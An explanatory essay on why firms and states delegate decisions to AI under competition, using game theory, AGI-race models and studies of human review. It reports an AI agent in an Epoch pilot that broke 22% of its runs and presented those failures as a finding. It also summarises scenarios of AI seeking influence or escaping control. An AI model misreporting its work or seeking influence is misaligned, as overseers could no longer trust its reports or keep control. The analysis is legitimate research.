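# Competitive delegation to AI and the limits of accurate information

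## Delegation, human control and the collective action problem

Competitive delegation to AI occurs when firms, armed forces and governments hand decisions to artificial intelligence because rivals that have done so gain an advantage over them. AI safety researchers, economists and strategists study it largely because it may continue even when everyone involved understands where it leads. Each organisation might prefer that people keep making decisions, yet still delegate because holding back alone would leave it behind its rivals without stopping them from delegating.

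If a lender's loan officers need a day to read an application and a competitor installs an AI system that answers in seconds, applicants who want the money that day will go to the competitor. Some of the lender's remaining applicants will be people the competitor has already turned down. The lender will keep losing applicants even if its managers believe, correctly, that their officers catch things the system misses and that after some years of automated lending nobody on the staff could explain whom the firm lends to and why.

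Fast, automated lenders and slower ones that rely on people both exist. Upstart, an American company whose AI models are used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that over 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side. Upstart (2026) reported that its lending in the second quarter of 2026 was 50% higher than a year earlier. Many banks are slower. The FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, reported in its 2024 *Small Business Lending Survey* that three in ten banks could approve a small, simple business loan within one business day, and three in four within five. Fewer than one in thirty let a scoring system approve loans by itself. Upstart deals mainly in consumer credit, which is a different market, so these figures do not show that fast lenders are taking business from slow ones. The banks also named customer service and relationships among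 their main advantages, which suggests that a slow lender can sometimes survive by offering something other than speed.

Online retail offers a closer comparison, because the fast and slow firms sell the same goods. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large American retailers. The fastest changed their prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so weekly, early on Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily firm charged 10% more than the fastest firm, and the weekly firms about 30% more. The fast firms' software monitored slower rivals and reacted to their price changes. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown described such a fast firm as having "outmaneuvered its slower rivals" without any collusion. The price gap is large, but all five firms were in business, and the software followed strategies that people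 had fixed beforehand. The study is therefore evidence that slowness can put a firm at a disadvantage, but not that it drives the firm out of business.

### What it means to keep control

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. A firm can delegate a decision even if a person still formally approves it. Human control is people's practical ability to understand, change or reverse what a system or an organisation does.

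In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a related distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, a system that draws up managers' options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though the managers still sign off. For example, a loan officer who confirms hundreds of recommendations a day, with no time to open the files, has the right to refuse any of them but has very little control over the decisions.

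Engineers and military planners classify the possible arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a lending system makes no loan until an officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the system lends by itself while the officer watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system lends and nobody can stop it in time. These labels describe procedure, which does not by itself determine how much control the person has. An attentive supervisor on the loop, with a working stop button and enough time to use it, may have more control than a hurried officer in the loop.

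Rivals can also weaken human control from outside. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by a careers-advice organisation, describes a hypothetical board that overrules its AI systems' advice. The share price then collapses because the systems had the better business strategy. The board keeps all its legal powers, but using them to overrule the systems has become too expensive.

### Two games

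Game theory can describe the lender's position compactly. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, and it should count everything that party cares about, including lost control as well as profit. A best reply is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other party does. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other party might do. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) also uses this standard definition, which does not require the outcome to be good.

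Suppose two lenders, A and B, each choose once without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for the equilibrium.

| | B keeps people deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both lenders keep people deciding, each gets 3. If only one delegates, it takes the other's customers and gets 5, while the holdout, the lender that keeps human judgement, gets 0. If both delegate, each gets 1, because neither has an advantage over the other and both still bear the loss of control. A therefore does better by delegating whether B keeps people deciding (5 against 3) or delegates (1 against 0). The same reasoning applies to B, so delegation is dominant for both, and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma,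 a stark form of collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would.

A has a reason to delegate however much it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it keeps people in charge and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, if it delegates. The payoff from delegating is larger for every *p*, even when A is certain that B will hold back (*p* = 1).

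The problem is different if we change one number so that a lender that delegates alone gets only 2, perhaps because it takes the blame for the system's mistakes while customers can still switch to a rival with human staff.

| | B keeps people deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps people deciding, A now does best by doing the same (3 against 2). If B delegates, A still does best by delegating (1 against 0). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both delegate. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each party lacks assurance about the other. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and delegating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely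 than not to do so. Hila points out that the mathematics alone does not explain how people settle on one of several equilibria. The explanation has to come from their beliefs, which accurate information can change. Two lenders who misjudge each other could both delegate purely by mistake and get 1 each.

The first table, rather than the second, usually results from an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a related case in which the harm is lost consumer demand instead of lost control. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and that loss is spread across every firm in the sector. In a two-firm version with illustrative numbers and no installation cost, automating a task saves a firm 3 and removes 4 from the sector's sales, half from each firm.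 A firm that automates alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both automate, each loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. The payoffs 1, 0, −1 and −2 have the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0, so this too is a prisoner's dilemma. With more firms, each bears a smaller share of the damage.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm can see exactly how automation turns into lost sales, and find that firms automate anyway. They conclude that the problem is a true externality, so communication could not resolve it as it could a coordination failure. Their proof is for a model in which firms choose once and simultaneously. It shows that knowledge can be insufficient to stop firms from automating, but whether it is insufficient in a given industry depends on the payoffs there.

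When a firm loses control by delegating to AI, the harm falls partly on the firm itself and partly on everyone else. A lender's own staff forget how to judge a loan, for example, and the lender has reason to be careful about that without any agreement with its rivals. The collective action problem comes from the harm to everyone else.

### Where the worry comes from

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and influential account of that wider harm in *What failure looks like* (2019), while noting that none of its concerns were new. The essay describes two scenarios other than a machine suddenly seizing power. In the first, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and human reasoning gradually loses its ability to compete with them. Some states try to slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".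 In the second, AI systems seek influence of their own. Christiano expected this danger to be widely understood in general terms but its severity to be hard to judge, so people might not mount a response before some clear accident. The essay did not forecast that failure was likely, and in the discussion below it, Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve enough of the technical problem to avoid catastrophe.

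*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) moved competition to the centre of the discussion. Its main story describes a "production web" of companies that adopt software able to do a manager's job. Companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind, the automated ones trade more and more with each other, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Critch then retells the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of dropping out, and the ending stays the same. Critch calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it tends toward one result whichever party carries out each step. Persuading or restraining a single company may therefore achieve little, so Critch looks for remedies that lower the competitive pressure on all of them. The stories are invented, and Critch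 chose to give them the same ending, so they only show how the mechanism would work if the pressure were strong enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what people stand to lose. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Firms need workers, whose wages return to firms as demand and have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI does the work, fights and generates the tax revenue, governments and firms will no longer need people and will lose much of their reason to keep them educated, represented or content. The nearest precedent the paper offers is the rentier state, which is funded by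 oil or similar income, so it depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

No single lender makes a government independent of its citizens by automating loan approval, but each organisation that automates slightly reduces society's reliance on people. The organisation keeps the savings, while the resulting loss of influence is an externality that falls on the whole population. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, and states that rely on people for defence or administration would face the same pressure from other states. They argue that even if people notice, coordinating a response becomes harder, because companies enriched by AI can use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which citizens would need in order to restrain them.

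These arguments rest on mechanism and analogy, and their proponents differ in how much weight they give them. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such outcomes are, and lists the objection that advanced AI might itself help people solve the problem. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman similarly suggested that a long, helpless drift would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo much of the damage. This reply has force against slow decline through confusion, but less where competitors are the obstacle, because a firm with trustworthy AI is still penalized for using it more slowly than a rival does.

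*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the bluntest statement of the penalty for not delegating to AI. It says that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions "will find themselves outpaced by competitors who do". AI decision-makers replace managers without anyone intending to surrender authority, and each step makes the next harder to avoid because people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. The paper asserts this penalty but does not measure it, and the size of the penalty determines whether those who refuse merely become poorer or fail to survive.

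These arguments lead to the thesis to be tested, that a truthful warning changes what the parties know but not their incentives. A truthful warning here is an accurate, believed statement that delegation will erode human control. The thesis goes further than either of the early stories. Christiano's public has only a vague idea of the danger, and Critch's reaches "collective certainty" when it is too late to act, so a clearer or earlier warning might have helped in both cases. The thesis supposes that the parties delegate even when the warning is clear, early and believed. In the first table they do, unless the warning reveals a loss to the delegating firm itself that it had not counted. In the second table, lenders can both hold back once they learn that each would do so if the other did. Real competitors may be in either position. Critch acknowledges this, noting that competition is likely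 to work differently from one industry to another and that races to the top have also happened.

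## How each organisation's best choice becomes delegation

Most industries have more than two firms, and each firm that delegates can slightly harm all the others. Suppose *N* firms each decide once whether to delegate, without seeing the others' decisions. A firm that delegates gains *g* from lower costs and faster service, but it also reduces every firm's payoff, including its own, by *c* through lost control. In lending, *c* might represent the harm from having fewer people who know how to judge a loan, or from automated lenders reacting to one another in ways that no lender's staff can follow.

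If *k* rivals have delegated, a firm that keeps people deciding gets −*kc*, and a firm that also delegates gets *g* − (*k* + 1)*c*. The difference is *g* − *c* whatever *k* is, so a firm delegates whenever *g* exceeds *c* and need not guess what its rivals will do. If all *N* firms delegate, each gets *g* − *Nc*, compared with 0 if none do, so they are all worse off when *Nc* exceeds *g*. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when *g* is larger than *c* but smaller than *Nc*.

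Ten firms with *g* = 6 and *c* = 1 fall inside that range.

| Rivals that have delegated | Payoff from keeping people deciding | Payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 6 | −6 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −4 |

Delegating gives a firm 5 more than holding back in every row, so it is the dominant choice, and all ten firms finish at −4 instead of 0. Each firm that delegates adds 5 to its own payoff and takes 1 from each of its nine rivals, which lowers the group's total by 4. The delegating firms may not notice the harm at first, because each is still ahead of where it began as long as no more than five have delegated. When a sixth delegates, their payoffs fall back to 0, and when a seventh does, even the delegating firms are worse off than at the start.

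An agreement to hold back can benefit its members even if some firms don't join. If seven firms hold back while three delegate, the seven get −3 each, which is better than the −4 each would get if all ten delegated. But the three outsiders get 3 each, and a member that leaves the agreement goes from −3 to 2. The seven therefore need some reason beyond immediate interest to stay in the agreement.

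The dilemma disappears when *g* is outside the range from *c* to *Nc*. If *g* is less than *c*, a firm's own share of the harm deters it and nobody delegates. If *g* is more than *Nc*, every firm gains when all delegate: with *g* = 12, each of the ten ends up with 2. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock, and it can turn into a dilemma when losses arrive late. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both develop it safely. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding the disaster that their accumulated risk can cause. If the chance of disaster is above about 13%, both would do better by always being safe, even though being unsafe gets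 them more in each round.

Firms can also be in Deadlock while other people lose. With *g* = 12, the ten firms have no reason to regret delegating or to agree on restraint, even if each delegation harms customers, workers and citizens far more than it benefits the firm. Those people are not players in the game, so its payoffs leave out their loss.

In the ten-firm model, *c* stays the same however many firms there are. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead divide a fixed loss of consumer demand among the firms. In the earlier example of their model, automating a task saves the firm 3 but loses the sector 4 in sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and leave the task to a worker, while one of ten competing firms would bear only 0.4 and automate. If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms automate only some of them, but still more than would maximise their joint profit. With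 one set of illustrative values and very many competitors, they automate twice that amount. The result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Automation then adds to demand, each firm captures only part of the benefit, and competing firms automate too little. The trap therefore depends on delegation harming others on balance.

### A tipping point

The gain from delegating may also depend on how many rivals have already done it, because a firm that holds out loses more customers when it has more fast rivals. Suppose *c* is 2 and the gain from switching is 0.5 + 0.6*k*, where *k* is the number of rivals that have delegated. The 0.5 is a saving the firm makes in any case, and the 0.6 is business that each delegating rival would otherwise take from it.

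| Rivals that have delegated | Gain from switching | Own share of lost control | Net effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2 | +0.3 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 2 | +3.9 |

No firm wants to delegate first, but once three rivals have delegated, every remaining firm does better by following. This is an assurance game with ten players. It is an equilibrium for no firm to delegate, because a firm that delegated alone would lose 1.5. It is also an equilibrium for all ten to delegate, because a lone holdout would be 3.9 worse off. Each firm gets −19.5 if all delegate, far worse than the 0 it gets if none do.

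When exactly three lenders have delegated, the outcome is still open. Each of the seven holdouts would gain 0.3 by delegating, but each of the three early movers has only two delegating rivals and would gain 0.3 by going back. The result depends on whether a holdout delegates before an early mover goes back, and a lender that has dismissed its loan officers cannot quickly rehire them. Once a fourth lender delegates, none of the four would gain by going back.

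The early movers may be acting sensibly. A start-up that never employed loan officers might save 3 by automating, rather than 0.5, and would do so whatever other firms did. Three such start-ups are enough to make seven established firms delegate too, although all seven would have preferred that nobody begin. Fear that rivals will delegate can have the same effect. Because the gain from delegating rises linearly with the number of rivals that delegate, a firm needs to consider only the expected number, and it breaks even when it expects 2.5 of its nine rivals to delegate. A firm that puts each rival's chance of delegating above about 28% should therefore delegate at once, even if no rival was going to.

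In other markets the gain may shrink as rivals delegate. The first lender to answer in seconds attracts the impatient customers, leaving few for the tenth. With *c* still at 2 and a gain of 6.5 − *k*, exactly five of the ten firms delegate. A sixth would gain only 1.5, which is less than *c*, so it keeps its loan officers. The two-player version of this game is called chicken, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The banks that told the FDIC they compete on service and relationships may be in such a market, where some firms could hold out indefinitely.

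### Which game is the AI race?

Researchers have debated these orderings in most detail for a related case, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people at most or all cognitive tasks. Building such a system differs from delegating decisions to one, but the payoffs are similar because both bring a private advantage and a shared danger.

Many writers treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI safety risks as games, classifies capability races as one. In one of its scenarios, which concerns delegation itself, a defence minister whose laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation negotiates limits with a rival state. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits, because that gives a decisive advantage in the air. The dilemma depends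 on this ranking, which the scenario stipulates without evidence. The benchmark classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the minister's kind of ranking for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They give two states 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the intended ranking is clear from the text. This is again an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. At these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

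They accept the assumption of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that a system that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. It would threaten the state that built it if it escaped control, and even under control it could let a handful of people overturn that state's democracy.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also deny that racing benefits the racer. They revise the payoffs one premise at a time, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on each premise.

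| Premise added | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. A more dangerous race is a worse outcome, but each state still does best by racing. In the third row, racing alone is only as good as mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Only the last row gives a state a positive reason to hold back when its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have understated their case, since a catastrophe caused by a lone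 racer would also hit that racer, which should lower its payoff of 4 too.

In a model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, a country that races alone does bear a loss from the danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, also written *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expectation from the better odds and loses *c*.

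If that improvement is worth more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the game is an assurance game. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the improvement is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* = 1 and an assurance game if *c* = 3. Abraham and colleagues also work out when the race would be a game of chicken, but they consider the conditions unrealistic for AGI because the slower country would have to be more likely to win.

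The inequality implies that the two sides must disagree about, among other things, how much better it is to win than to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. For such officials *B* is so low that almost any race is a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from Katzke and Futerman that is awkward for their own argument, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the government regards a Chinese system as at least as bad as losing control, it will build. The example is still consistent with a trust dilemma, because the 20% depends on China's conduct, and a credible assurance that brought it below 10%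 would reverse the decision.

The sides also disagree about how much of the danger the racer bears. Katzke and Futerman have a strong case here if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing believe, because losing control of it would then be catastrophic for the developer too. Even a purely self-interested racer would have reason to take this into account. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end for both. If the risk is low, both race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is.

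The third disagreement is about whether a lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could steal the leading model, train its own system on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. A narrow lead may also not be enough for military dominance. The main objection is that AI that speeds up AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. They reply that such rapid progress would also make it less likely that anyone stayed in control. This reply is reasonable, but it again depends on how great the danger of losing control is, so the doubts about a lasting lead are not a fully independent argument.

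So neither label fits every AI race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive both games, and two others, from a single model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the rivals are nearly level and see the cost of lost control as modest, both race. If they see the cost as higher, the result is an assurance game, and if they see it as very high, both pause voluntarily. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is limited at present but growing as more people take the danger seriously.

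Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. If it is not, the United States would have a strong reason to hold back in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### From AI races to ordinary firms

A lender can apply the RAND inequality by comparing what its delegation adds to its profits (*g*) with what it adds to its own losses (*c*). The argument for restraint by a superintelligence developer mostly does not apply to a lender, because automating loan approval does not risk destroying the lender along with everyone else. The lender adds slightly to a slow, general loss of control and bears a small fraction of the resulting harm, so *g* easily exceeds *c* unless its own lost skills or legal liability are large. An ordinary industry may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if Katzke and Futerman are right about superintelligence.

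Doubts about whether a lead will last also apply poorly to companies. A state may see little point in racing for an advantage that a rival can steal, but a lender profits from a few months of extra customers and loses customers if it fails to match a rival. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI makes over-automation worse for a related reason. Each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel out when they all do so.

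Holding back is also easier to sustain in ordinary delegation than in the RAND model, where one accelerating country is enough to bring the shared cost on everyone. If there were ten countries in that model and each had a 95% chance of holding back, any one of them would have only a 63% chance that all nine others did. In the tipping-point example, holding back remains a firm's best choice even if two rivals delegate. If each rival has the same 95% chance of holding back, there is about a 99% chance that no more than two will delegate.

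Firms also compete repeatedly, whereas AGI arrives only once. Suppose the ten firms with *g* = 6 and *c* = 1 choose afresh every quarter, and all of them delegate permanently once one does. The first firm to delegate gains 5 once, then gets −4 a quarter instead of 0. It does better to hold back if it values each quarter's payoff at more than five-ninths of the previous quarter's. Abraham and colleagues note that such threats of permanent delegation work only if the players are patient and do not know which round will be the last. Repeated play can also sharpen rivalry, however, as Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only after Root adds existential risks that accumulate.

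Threats and assurances both require firms to see what their rivals are doing, which is harder for ordinary firms than for superintelligence developers. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban on superintelligence projects, which would stand out from civilian AI and which no economy yet depends on. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses look nearly alike and both will be widespread. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time. A lender has the same difficulty, since it can see how fast a competitor answers applicants but not whether the competitor's officers read the files before signing.

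## What keeping a human in the loop costs

The ten-firm model takes *g*, a firm's private gain from delegating, as given. For a real firm, *g* is what it saves by taking a person out of a decision, minus the value that person added. If people add more value than they cost, *g* is negative, firms that don't delegate do not fall behind, and there is no dilemma.

Keeping people in the loop can cost a firm money in four ways. The firm pays their wages, customers wait for them to decide, they sometimes overrule a system that was right, and they can handle only a limited number of cases.

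### Delay, wages and volume

Researchers measure delay by timing the same task with and without people. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses an extreme case. Eight language models together took less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of published studies. A human coder would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. But the models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so using them saves somewhat less time if a person has to check the variables with low accuracy.

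AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can take much longer than an automated loan decision. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, down from 75 minutes for an earlier model. If a person then needs five minutes to approve the result, the task takes an eighth longer. The same five minutes would make a one-second loan decision about 300 times as long. As agents speed up, approval adds proportionally more time, since five minutes was only a fifteenth of the earlier model's time.

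The wage cost is the time a person spends on each decision multiplied by their pay. Suppose a loan officer earning $48 an hour spends ten minutes on a file, which costs $8, and the AI system costs $1 per file. A holdout that uses both pays $9, and its automated rival pays $1. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a year later the rival would pay about 8 cents and the holdout $8.08. The ratio would rise from 9 to about 100, but the gap would still be $8, which hardly matters on a $50,000 loan but would be ruinous on a decision worth 50 cents.

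AI is not always the cheaper option. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models. Agents can also create work for people. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, tested agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* argues that the number of jobs the agents finished is less informative than what it took to get them to finish, and who had to supply it.

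Human review limits volume because staff can examine only some of the cases they receive. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, an investor in a company that automates security investigations said that analysts might inspect only 1% of the alerts they receive and filter the rest with simple rules. The investor has a product to promote, but if the figure is roughly right, AI would replace a crude rule rather than an analyst for the other 99%. It could therefore be a good deal worse than a human analyst and still be worth having.

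Automating one step can also overload the people responsible for the next. AI has made finding software flaws faster, but Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages.

### When people overrule a better system

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches a share *h* of those errors, but also overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if *eh* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*.

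Suppose an AI system is wrong 10% of the time, and a human reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. For every 100 decisions, review removes 5 errors and adds 1.8, a net reduction of 3.2 errors. If a new system is wrong only 2% of the time and the reviewer catches and overturns decisions at the same rates, review removes 1 error and adds almost 2, so the firm would make fewer errors without it.

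To measure this cost, experimenters have people alone, AI alone and people with AI do the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations usually beat people working alone, but on average they did somewhat worse than the better of the two. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Hedges' *g* (unrelated to the gain *g* above) is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

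The average effect of combining humans and AI differed significantly between kinds of task. It was negative (−0.27) when the task was to choose among given options and positive (+0.19) when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. However, only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

For a holdout, it is more useful to split the results by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI helped where people had outperformed it (+0.46), but adding people hurt where the AI had outperformed them (−0.54). *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. A firm that gave its moderators this system would improve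 their accuracy by 14 percentage points but would still be less accurate than a rival that had replaced its moderators with the AI.

These experiments predate the current models, so they are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Their finding about override errors may still hold, because it depends on whether people can tell when the system is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the system's explanations or its stated confidence.

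### Diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, reports that the company's system MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

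*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the method in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or the AI starts from a short account of the patient and must request everything else. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals findings only on request. In that version, the AI scored 80% and the physicians, who had no reference works, scored 20%. An obvious objection was that real doctors look things up. In the 2026 study, access to references raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, which left most of the gap in place.

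The study also included no specialist teams and did not establish whether any patient would have fared better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. A simulated patient does not give a confused history or look sicker than the chart suggests. More importantly, the study compared AI without doctors to doctors without AI. It shows that a hospital might fall behind in diagnosis if it refused to use such a system at all, but not if its doctors consulted the system. Microsoft's planned hospital study will likewise compare the system's assessments with those physicians reach independently.

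Results with other systems are mixed. In another *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. TechSpot notes, however, that the model worked without images, sounds or nonverbal cues. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 publicly available models, tested on 29 cases during 2025, often made mistakes when working through possible diagnoses. Evaluators in that study scored every stage of the reasoning, while Microsoft's headline figure counts only the final diagnosis.

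There is also evidence that doctors and AI together can diagnose more accurately than either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were the most accurate, because people and machines made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Adding a person to a group of AI models made the group more accurate, so even a fully automated rival would have benefited from adding a doctor.

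Vaccaro and colleagues studied a different arrangement, so their findings don't contradict this one. In nearly all of their experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In the Max Planck study, people and models diagnosed separately and a rule combined their answers, so nobody could overrule a correct AI on a hunch. This preserves the value of human judgement but saves no wages or time, since a doctor still has to work through every case. It also removes the human veto, which is usually the reason for having a human in the loop.

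### When delegation fails

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could take over its staff's work by giving them 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about the same context as a new employee, a workspace and one attempt without human help. The top two models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. By November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the best model met 82%, but still none of the six models met the employee standard.

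*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who received that report without a researcher to check it would have believed something false about those models. All the submissions would have needed rejection or revision had they come from a person, so a score of 65% does not mean that two thirds of the work is done.

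However, the test is biased in favor of people. Epoch removed a chart-making task because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes the test understate what AI can do.

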